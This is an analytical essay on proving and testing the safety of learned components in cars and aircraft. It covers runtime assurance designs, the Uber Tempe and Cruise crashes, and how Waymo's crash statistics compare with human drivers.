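Researchers can search for a harmful change instead of proving that none exists. The public benchmark RobustBench reports a network's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images the network still classifies correctly after a set of strong attacks. The National Academies committee wrote that researchers had not raised robust accuracy much above 70 per cent.

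That was slightly out of date by the committee's cut-off. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent in 2024, on small images with each pixel changed by at most 8 out of 255. Their paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, predicts that performance would level off near 90 per cent even with larger models and more data. Human performance on such images also seems to level off near 90 per cent. Some attacks alter the picture so much that the original label no longer fits, so the benchmark's realistic ceiling is probably below 100 per cent.

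Provable robustness is much lower than the robust accuracy measured by searching for attacks. That measure can only overstate how robust a network is, because the search may miss an attack that works, while a proof can only understate it. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to make proofs easier. With changes of up to 2 out of 255, one network was right on 84 per cent of ordinary images and provably right on 66 per cent under every allowed change. With changes of up to 8, the figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent. A carmaker that wanted proof would have to accept many more ordinary mistakes, which seems worthwhile only if attacks are a serious threat.

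Robust accuracy also doesn't measure failures per hour. An attacker deliberately chooses the worst change, whereas dirt lands on a lens by chance. To turn the score into a risk, an engineer would need to know how often somebody will attack the car, which can't be estimated from past driving data.

### Choosing what to measure

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the measure chosen. Littlewood and Strigini describe four common measures, which apply to learned systems as follows.

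| Measure | When it is suitable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour | The system acts all the time | Lane keeping |
| Failures per demand | The system acts only in an emergency | Automatic braking |
| Chance of completing a mission | Use has a clear beginning and end | A drone delivery |
| Share of time available | Harm depends on how long the system is down | Monitoring a power grid |

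Suppose a braking system is allowed to miss a pedestrian once in 10 million hours of driving, and a driver needs it once in 1,000 hours. It can then fail once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Testers can show this by staging 30,000 such events without a failure, whereas ordinary driving would take 30 million hours. Needless braking requires a separate limit per hour because it can happen at any time. An average accuracy score would combine the two kinds of mistake.

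Less demanding targets are even easier to verify by testing. The No Entry warning that Pai analysed may miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations, so about 15,000 operations without a miss would be enough. Testing can therefore support a learned component with a modest role, provided that the tests represent real use.

The committee wants metrics for specific tasks and scenarios under gap 10, but it doubts that engineers can define meaningful ones for a model alone. If a system can't detect when it has left its operational domain, nobody knows which conditions its measured error rate applies to. This is a good reason to measure the whole system instead, as the committee proposes under gap 9. Testers can count how often a car fails to stop for a pedestrian without deciding which of its networks was wrong. They still need a separate count for each set of conditions, since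 a car that never fails by day may fail often in fog.

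## Whether runtime safeguards can make up for an unreliable component

Engineers can seldom show in advance that a learned component will almost never fail, so the National Academies committee wants the rest of the system to catch the component's mistakes during operation. At the webinar that Frueh covered, Dietterich said designers must include redundancy and guardrails that detect a probable mistake and switch to a more reliable backup. Pappas wanted engineers to develop "safety filters, guardrails" for every safety-critical use of machine learning.

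The National Academies committee wrote little about how to build runtime safeguards. It suggests adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) for cases where a camera fails to recognise something, but its chapters on engineering and research contain no design for the switch itself. The committee also warns, in its discussion of gap 10, that extra safeguards may not fully make up for a model that has degraded or can't recognise an object.

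Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades. Their approach, called runtime assurance, is to monitor a system in operation and override an untrusted component when safety is threatened.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers safely.

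1. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command, such as staying at 50 km/h.
2. A monitor calculates where the machine will be a moment later if it carries out the command.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the command goes through.
4. If not, the system switches to the backup, a simple controller that engineers have verified, such as full braking.
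5. The backup stays in control until the danger has passed or a person resets the system.

The safety argument rests on the monitor and the backup. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the verification when they change the advanced controller. This would help greatly with the committee's outer loop, because each retraining weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Hobbs and colleagues still want engineers to have some confidence in the advanced controller rather than rely on runtime assurance alone.

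### The last safe moment to brake

A monitor has to act before the machine breaks a safety rule. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can prevent the crash.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, towards a lorry that has broken down 60 metres ahead. The backup is full braking, which slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. The monitor has to allow for three distances:

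- 19.3 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on (13.9² / (2 × 5));
- 5.6 metres while the brake pressure builds up, if that takes 0.4 seconds;
- 1.4 metres between checks, if the monitor runs ten times a second.

The system must therefore switch to the backup when the lorry is 26.3 metres away, which gives the learned controller about 2.4 seconds to react first. If the controller brakes gently from the start, slowing the car by 2 metres per second every second, the car stops about 12 metres short of the lorry and the backup is never needed.

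The result depends on how quickly the car can slow down. On a slippery road where full braking slows it by only 4 metres per second every second, the car can hit the lorry at up to 22 km/h, even when the monitor and the backup both work as designed.

### Safety filters and reachability checks

Sudden full braking is unpleasant for passengers, and frequent switching can wear out equipment. A safety filter intervenes more gradually. It uses a function h that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. For the car, ignoring delays, h can be the distance to the lorry minus the stopping distance:

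h = d − v² / (2a)

Here d is the distance to the lorry, v is the car's speed and a is the hardest braking available. The function is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality lets h fall quickly when the car is far from danger and more slowly as it gets closer. When h reaches zero, it may not fall any further, so the car never crosses the boundary. At each moment, the filter picks the command closest to the learned controller's own that satisfies the inequality.

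Suppose α(h) = 0.5h. If the car brakes at a rate b, then h changes at the rate v(b/a − 1), and the inequality becomes:

b ≥ a × (1 − 0.5h / v)

For a car still travelling at 50 km/h, this gives the following limits.

| Distance to the lorry (m) | h (m) | Least braking allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40.7 | None |
| 40 | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| 19.3 | 0 | 5 (full braking) |

The filter starts to require braking about 47 metres from the lorry. This makes the ride smoother than a sudden switch would, but it restricts the learned controller earlier.

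Engineers often can't find a suitable h for a more complicated machine, such as an aircraft. The computer can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the next position and check that it stays within the limits and ends in a safe state. In a reachability check, the computer calculates every position the machine might reach, given uncertainty about factors such as the brakes and wind. If the car's full braking could be as weak as 4 metres per second every second, the monitor has to switch to it 31 metres from the lorry instead of 26. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to errors as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

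With this method, even the backup can be a neural network. It proposes escape paths, and the simulation checks each one. If a new path fails the check, the machine follows the last path that passed.

### Redundancy and common causes

A backup helps much less if it fails at the same time as the main component. Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each have a 10⁻³ chance of failing in any given hour. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a common cause, such as heavy snow covering both sensors:

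0.1 × 10⁻³ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 10⁻⁴

The pair is now a hundred times more likely to fail. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help, because the snow would cover its sensor too.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both channels fail in an hour |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 per cent | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 per cent | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 per cent | 10⁻⁴ |
| All | 10⁻³ |

Engineers therefore usually gain more by making the channels different than by adding copies. *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising AI agents in engineering, reports that the nuclear industry's main concern about common-cause failure in digital control systems is software faults shared by every identical copy, and that its established defence is to use different designs.

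Combining different types of sensor can protect a car in the same way. Camera software may misidentify a crouching man as a bin, but a lidar can still detect an object 90 centimetres high in the road, and the car can stop without identifying it.

If a learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, the monitor can miss at most one mistake in a million if the whole system is to achieve a rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to stage about 3 million mistakes, and the monitor would have to catch every one.

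Those tests must use the kinds of mistake the controller actually makes. A monitor might miss one in 1,000 obstacles overall but one in ten of the obstacles the controller misses, because the same fog hides them from both. The system would then fail once in 10,000 hours.

False alarms also limit what a monitor can do. A car's monitor that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raised a false alarm, the car would brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving, perhaps with a lorry close behind.

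### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best evidence that runtime assurance saves lives comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which US Air Force F-16s have carried since late 2014. The system uses navigation data and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

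Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Warnings sounded in the cockpit, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

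Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the collision-avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which may be an older count. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, and the laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. That is an excellent result for a fighter aircraft, but a monitor that misses one case in 50 falls far short of a one-in-a-million failure rate.

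Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They had good reason, since one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to make the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

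Auto GCAS is weaker evidence than it might seem that runtime safeguards can make up for an unreliable machine learning component. It supervises a human pilot and, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, contains no learned component. It also has a map of the fixed terrain it must avoid before take-off, whereas a car's monitor has to detect moving pedestrians during the drive.

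### Newer tests and the ASTM standard

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a safety filter based on control barrier functions on a modified F-16, as they report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. The filter blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is well within its limits and rises to 1 at the boundary. During five flights in September 2024, the researchers told the pilot to try to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter passed all 14 tests. It kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, for example, while the pilot tried to fly through both.

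The g-force exceeded its limit several times, by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the filter's model assumes. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the researchers suggest preventing this by adding limits on the aircraft's angles. The need for these additions shows that a filter protects only against the dangers its designers have listed. Like Auto GCAS, the filter supervised a human pilot in these tests, although the researchers designed it for AI pilots as well.

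Singletary and colleagues also cite a neural network that taxied an aircraft among the successes of runtime assurance, but give no figures. Landing would need a different safeguard from the F-16's Auto GCAS, which is designed not to activate during landings.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) deal directly with learned perception in *Synergistic Simplex*. They build on an earlier design in which a conventional lidar program checks a car's learned obstacle detector. The program doesn't classify objects. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies:

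y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, the program would detect the crouching man, at 90 centimetres, from 70 metres away. But it would be guaranteed to detect a 30-centimetre object, such as a person lying flat, only from 10 metres. With the brakes and delays in the lorry example, the car would be guaranteed to stop in time only if it drove at 28 km/h or less.

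In the earlier design, the only override is a full stop, so the car can be slow and overcautious even when the learned detector works perfectly. Bansal and colleagues improve this in two ways. First, when the learned planner breaks a safety limit, the safety program reports which one, and the planner can propose another path. The program stops the car only if the new path is also unsafe. Second, the program may use the learned lane detector, for instance to ignore objects outside the car's path, although safety standards normally prohibit this use of learned outputs.

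The researchers prove that the first change is safe if the checks are correct, a safe action is always available and the car stays within the conditions the program was designed for. The second change is riskier. They treat lane detection as independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output, but both can use the same sensor data. Dirt on a shared sensor could still cause errors in both.

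The standards organisation ASTM publishes F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first edition used the Simplex architecture and the second allowed for safety filters. Under this approach, engineers concentrate verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup. The standard also covers aircraft with several backups, which can conflict. For example, a turn to avoid another aircraft might take a drone into a no-fly zone, so designers have to decide which danger takes priority.

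### Monitors that rely on the same perception

The most serious objection to runtime assurance for cars is that the monitor often depends on learned perception too. A safety filter needs the distance d to the nearest obstacle. If d comes from a network that has failed to detect a pedestrian, the filter calculates a large safety margin h and lets the car continue. The mathematical proof is still valid, but it guarantees safety only if d is correct.

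The domain detector that the National Academies committee suggests relies on learned software to notice fog, so it may share the errors it is supposed to contain. Carchidi's doubts about containing a component's errors are strongest in this case.

Where possible, engineers can use measurements that need no learning, such as an aircraft's altitude or a lidar's distance reading. They can also subtract a margin for error from d, which works well if the component has detected the obstacle and its uncertainty is calibrated. The monitor can also check its own assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex layer that gives the learned controller authority only while the conditions behind the safety argument hold. With such a layer, a car might have to slow down when its lidar is dirty, even if the road looks clear.

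These replies work better when a safeguard checks a physical limit than when it must interpret a situation. A lidar can measure the distance to a child at the kerb, but that distance doesn't show whether she is about to run into the road. The only remedy is to slow the car down in advance, as it is for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle.

### Machines that have no safe stop

A backup needs a safe state to put the machine in. For a warehouse robot, this is usually standing still. A car can stop too, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and an aeroplane can't stop in the air.

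Hobbs and colleagues answer that a safe state can be a movement the machine can repeat, such as an aeroplane circling in clear airspace or a spacecraft following an orbit that keeps it away from others. This gives the crew or controllers time. An aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs low, however, so designers also need a further backup that can land it.

Runtime safeguards are harder to design for surgery because a robot can stop moving its needle, but the patient continues to breathe and may be bleeding. The safe action depends on the stage of the operation, so a simple backup program may not be able to choose it, and the usual solution is to have a surgeon ready to take over. In a power grid, operators can replace a learned controller with a conventional one, but only if the conventional controller can handle the state the learned one has left the grid in.

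Designers can often give a system options between carrying on and stopping. The National Academies committee suggests that a car unsure about an object at night could slow down and turn up its headlights, and that it should leave a very large gap around an unfamiliar object that looks able to move. If the car takes these milder steps early enough, it will rarely need to stop completely.

### Human takeover

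When no automatic backup is good enough, designers usually rely on a person to take over. A person can understand situations that no monitor covers, and is less likely than a second neural network to make the same mistake as the first. But people are slow to take over when they haven't been in control. Suppose a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. At 50 km/h, the car travels 69 metres before the driver brakes and needs another 19 to stop. The car would have to alert the driver 88 metres before reaching the lorry, which was only 60 metres away at the start of the example.

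A person who is paying attention may still be unable to help. The instructor in Arizona was watching a single aircraft and recognised the danger, but he could only shout over the radio. The safety driver in Uber's test car didn't prevent the fatal crash in 2018 either.

Supervision gets harder as one person watches more machines. If each of 50 factory robots needs five minutes of help once in an eight-hour shift, the supervisor is busy for 250 of the 480 minutes. When a robot needs help, the supervisor will already be busy about half the time. Better robots would need help less often, but then the supervisor would get less practice at taking over.

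Human takeover is a poor safeguard when a person has only seconds to respond, and a much better one after the machine has reached a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which the backup keeps control until a human operator has assessed the problem and handed control back. A factory robot could stop by itself and wait for the supervisor to restart it. The factory would lose some production during the delay, but nobody's safety would depend on how quickly the supervisor responded.

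## Whether safety must be proved before deployment, and what automated cars have shown

Engineers can keep a factory robot behind a fence until they trust it, but developers of automated cars eventually have to test them on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part. The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is "sufficiently safe to operate" before it comes into broad use, so that regulators no longer wait for accidents before acting. Developers reply that their cars already crash less than human drivers, so delaying deployment also gets people hurt.

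### Prior review or staged deployment

The committee wants anyone who puts machine learning into a safety-critical system to plan the work and accept oversight, much as researchers who study human subjects in the United States do under institutional review boards. Those researchers submit their plan to a board before the experiment, the board reviews it again as the work changes, and the researchers must complete training in protecting their subjects.

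The best argument for requiring proof of safety before deployment is the lack of consent. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who sign a form and can withdraw, pedestrians can't opt out of meeting a test car. The company also gains from launching early, while other road users bear part of the risk.

The best argument for deployment is that delay also leads to injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If so, keeping them off the road for another year would result in about 45 more of these crashes.

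A company could also deploy in stages, starting with a few cars and expanding as evidence accumulates, because some safety claims take much less driving to support than others. At the human crash rates in Waymo's cities, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show that a car injures people less often than human drivers do. Showing the same for serious injuries would take about 14 million miles, and for deaths it would take hundreds of millions.

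But a company with a bad system could make the same argument before its launch. Waymo says its crash statistics aren't meant to establish that its cars are safe enough. It uses a safety case to argue that before it releases the software, and then checks the argument against the statistics. Both sides therefore accept that some evidence is needed before deployment, but they disagree about whether the company or an outsider should judge it. The committee doesn't say how much driving counts as "broad use".

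### Levels of driving automation

The National Academies committee uses the six levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic help, such as anti-lock brakes | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed in some conditions | Watches the road, ready to take over |
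| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving within a set domain | Nothing, within that domain |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

The committee then says that Levels 4 and 5 require driving in unmapped places. That contradicts its own definition of Level 4, which allows a predefined domain. It also doesn't match existing services such as Waymo's taxis, which are at Level 4 but, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out, travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

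The committee's worry about novelty is still justified. Even a map that includes kerbs, signs and buildings can't show which pedestrians a car will meet, so a mapped city is still an open world.

### The death in Tempe

In March 2018 a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The committee presents her death as an example of how perception errors can kill. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

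The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away. The software then changed its mind repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Next lane and stationary, alternately |
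| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Warning sounds; the car plans to slow gradually |

The labels contributed less to the crash than the way the software used them. Each time the software changed the object's label, it discarded the object's tracking history. The pedestrian's successive positions would have shown that something was crossing the road, even if the software could not tell what it was. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber later changed it to keep the history when a label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds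 before the original impact and avoided hitting her.

The braking design made things worse. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second every second, the software did nothing for one second while it checked for a false alarm and gave the operator a chance to act. If braking within that limit still couldn't prevent the crash, the software didn't brake hard to reduce the impact.

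When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 70 km/h. Police calculated that it could slow by about 9 metres per second every second on that road. At that rate it would have stopped in about 21 metres if the brakes had responded instantly. Brakes take a moment to build up pressure, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed than the actual 63 km/h.

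Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The radars in Uber's and Volvo's systems used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

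The remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. A police officer who later drove the same car to the spot could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 194 metres away.

Uber had given the operator a job that people do badly, and made it harder in autumn 2017 by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It rarely checked the video from the cameras facing its operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy this way in under a year. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan.

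### Whether perception error was the cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

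The National Academies committee's summary is misleading because it reports only the Board's findings about perception. A better classifier might have saved the victim, but so might better tracking, harder braking, the factory-fitted system or an attentive operator. The car recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. The accident is close to the kind Leveson warns about, in which parts that behave as designed combine to cause a death.

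The fuller story is a better argument for the committee's review boards. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing in the middle of the road, so it knew about the hazard. A reviewer who asked in 2017 what would happen if the only operator looked away could have found most of these weaknesses without examining the neural network. The NTSB made a similar proposal in 2019, recommending that Arizona have experts evaluate each company's plan for managing crashes and inattention before granting a testing permit.

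A review board can notice a missing safeguard, but it can't confirm that a car will fail only once in a hundred million miles. Many boards also belong to the university or hospital whose research they review. If a carmaker had its own board in the same way, the company would still decide whether to deploy, roughly as it does now.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its business after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over.

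Pulling over is normally a sensible safe state, but here the car pulled over without recognising that a person was underneath it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company later admitted that its report to federal regulators had left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo has much more favourable evidence. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The figures for human drivers exclude freeways.

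| Outcome of the crash | Waymo cars involved | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (per cent) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 | 79 to 85 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 | 77 to 85 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 | 85 to 99 |

The counts here are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are slightly too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the human rate, but chance still can't plausibly explain reductions this large.

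The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93 expected. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169 expected, which makes sense because even a carefully driven car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, that study found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The later figures are almost the same, although the mileage has grown nearly fivefold.

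Insurance data suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human-driven cars, even when those cars are also new. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90 per cent fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance.

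The best independent evidence is *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study led by Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The researchers read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and selected the crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, they found 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles, and compared them with 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion human miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06. The 95 per cent interval for that reduction, based on the 64 crashes and treating the human rate as exact, is about 60 to 76 per cent.

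The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco, though Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may have distorted the San Francisco result. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, but this figure means very little because it covers only 555,000 miles, a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have about two crashes.

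### How far the comparison can be trusted

Some of Waymo's choices favour its cars. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate to allow for an estimated 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. The adjustment is reasonable, because Waymo has to report crashes that many drivers would not, but the national estimate may not fit every city.

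Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Among the more severe crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless ones and 66 per cent of those with human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when the car was carrying passengers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap, so better driving explains only some of the injuries avoided.

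Choosing which human drivers to compare the cars with is harder. Waymo's comparison includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which Streetsblog USA considers far too low a bar. For collision tests, Waymo uses the stricter standard of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

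Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, takes the opposite view. In a statement in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people expect automated cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

The average driver is the right benchmark for estimating how many injuries a robotaxi fleet prevents if it replaces ordinary trips. But a regulator deciding how much risk to tolerate from a commercial service could fairly set a higher standard, as regulators already do for airlines.

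### What the figures can say about deaths

Waymo's figures can't yet show that its cars save lives. Its most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries and contains only three crashes. The company also leaves a crash out of that category until it has the police report. Two more crashes would reduce the improvement from 95 to about 91 per cent, which would still be excellent.

At the national death rate for human driving, about three deaths would occur in 271 million miles. Waymo cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo and killed a man in another car. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him.

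If automated cars had two deaths where three would be expected from human drivers, their true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a twelfth of the human rate to more than twice that rate. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, where speeds are higher. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since the same kinds of crash cause both, but that is an inference.

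*Rise of the machines* also states explicitly that the results apply only to the driverless Waymo vehicles it studied. They are not evidence about how a competitor's vehicles with different sensors and software would perform, or how Waymo's would perform in heavy snow.

### School buses and floods

Automated cars can have a good safety record on average and still repeat the same mistake. In 2025 Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses that had their lights flashing and stop signs out, which American drivers must not do because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district counted at least 19 cases that school year, some after Waymo had updated its software. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, which meant another software update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

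The Austin incidents do not appear in the injury statistics because no child was hurt. But the rule against passing stopped school buses protects against a rare and terrible accident, and every car in the fleet ran the same software. Human drivers also break the rule, though they don't all do so because of the same fault.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before the impact. This is another case of a hidden pedestrian, and the question for investigators is whether the car should have been going more slowly outside a school at that hour.

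Waymo has also suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars couldn't handle floods, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Withdrawing the cars was sensible, but ideally the company would have identified this limit before they reached the water.

### What 3,000 reported crashes means

The National Academies committee writes that self-driving companies have had to report all crashes since 2021, and that there have been more than 3,000. The number is a poor measure of danger, and it probably includes crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, which NHTSA's reporting order also covers. A person is still responsible for driving those cars.

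Jang counted only the filings for automated driving, which numbered 3,773 by August 2026. Many were updates or second reports of the same event. Excluding these duplicates, and crashes in car parks or with the automation switched off, left 2,450 incidents. Only 828 of them had happened by the end of 2024, about four months before the committee consulted the NHTSA page it cites for its figure.

A crash report doesn't imply that the automated car was at fault, or that anyone would normally have called the police. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS judged that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes were serious enough to report to the police. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or fixed objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang examined, other vehicles ran into the automated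 car about eight times as often as it ran into them.

### Reporting rules and their gaps

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they can leave out minor ones that cause less than $1,000 of property damage.

The order still doesn't require companies to publish their mileage, which is what researchers most need. The IIHS could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, although Cruise cars had been in 50 of the crashes it judged reportable. The institute also concluded that federal monitoring is inadequate for a large expansion of automated driving, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026). The institute's researchers had to read and classify each crash description, which they consider unsustainable as the fleets grow.

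Software could read the crash descriptions instead of people, but the companies write those descriptions. Jang had a language model classify them and checked its answers against the structured data in the same reports. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to the model drifting towards the company's framing of events. Among the reports whose structured data named a police agency, the model classified almost half of the crashes as too minor for the police, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police.

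This is a strong argument for the independent analysis that the National Academies committee wants. Under its proposal, companies would regularly report to a publicly funded body the crashes and near misses that happen because a system misreads its surroundings, as aviation companies already do with the FAA. The body would publish its analyses, much as crash-test results are public now. Experts would also keep updating the test scenarios to reflect recent failures, so that companies couldn't design a car to pass a known set.

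Near misses are the most valuable addition. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone has no crash to report, and in Austin the school district counted the violations. The Uber car's software had trouble with people crossing away from crosswalks, whom operators routinely encountered. A record of how the software classified them could have exposed the fault before anyone died. Companies may resist reporting near misses because a long list looks bad beside a rival's short one. In the webinar Frueh covered, committee member Jonathan How said that openness about near misses is essential to public trust.

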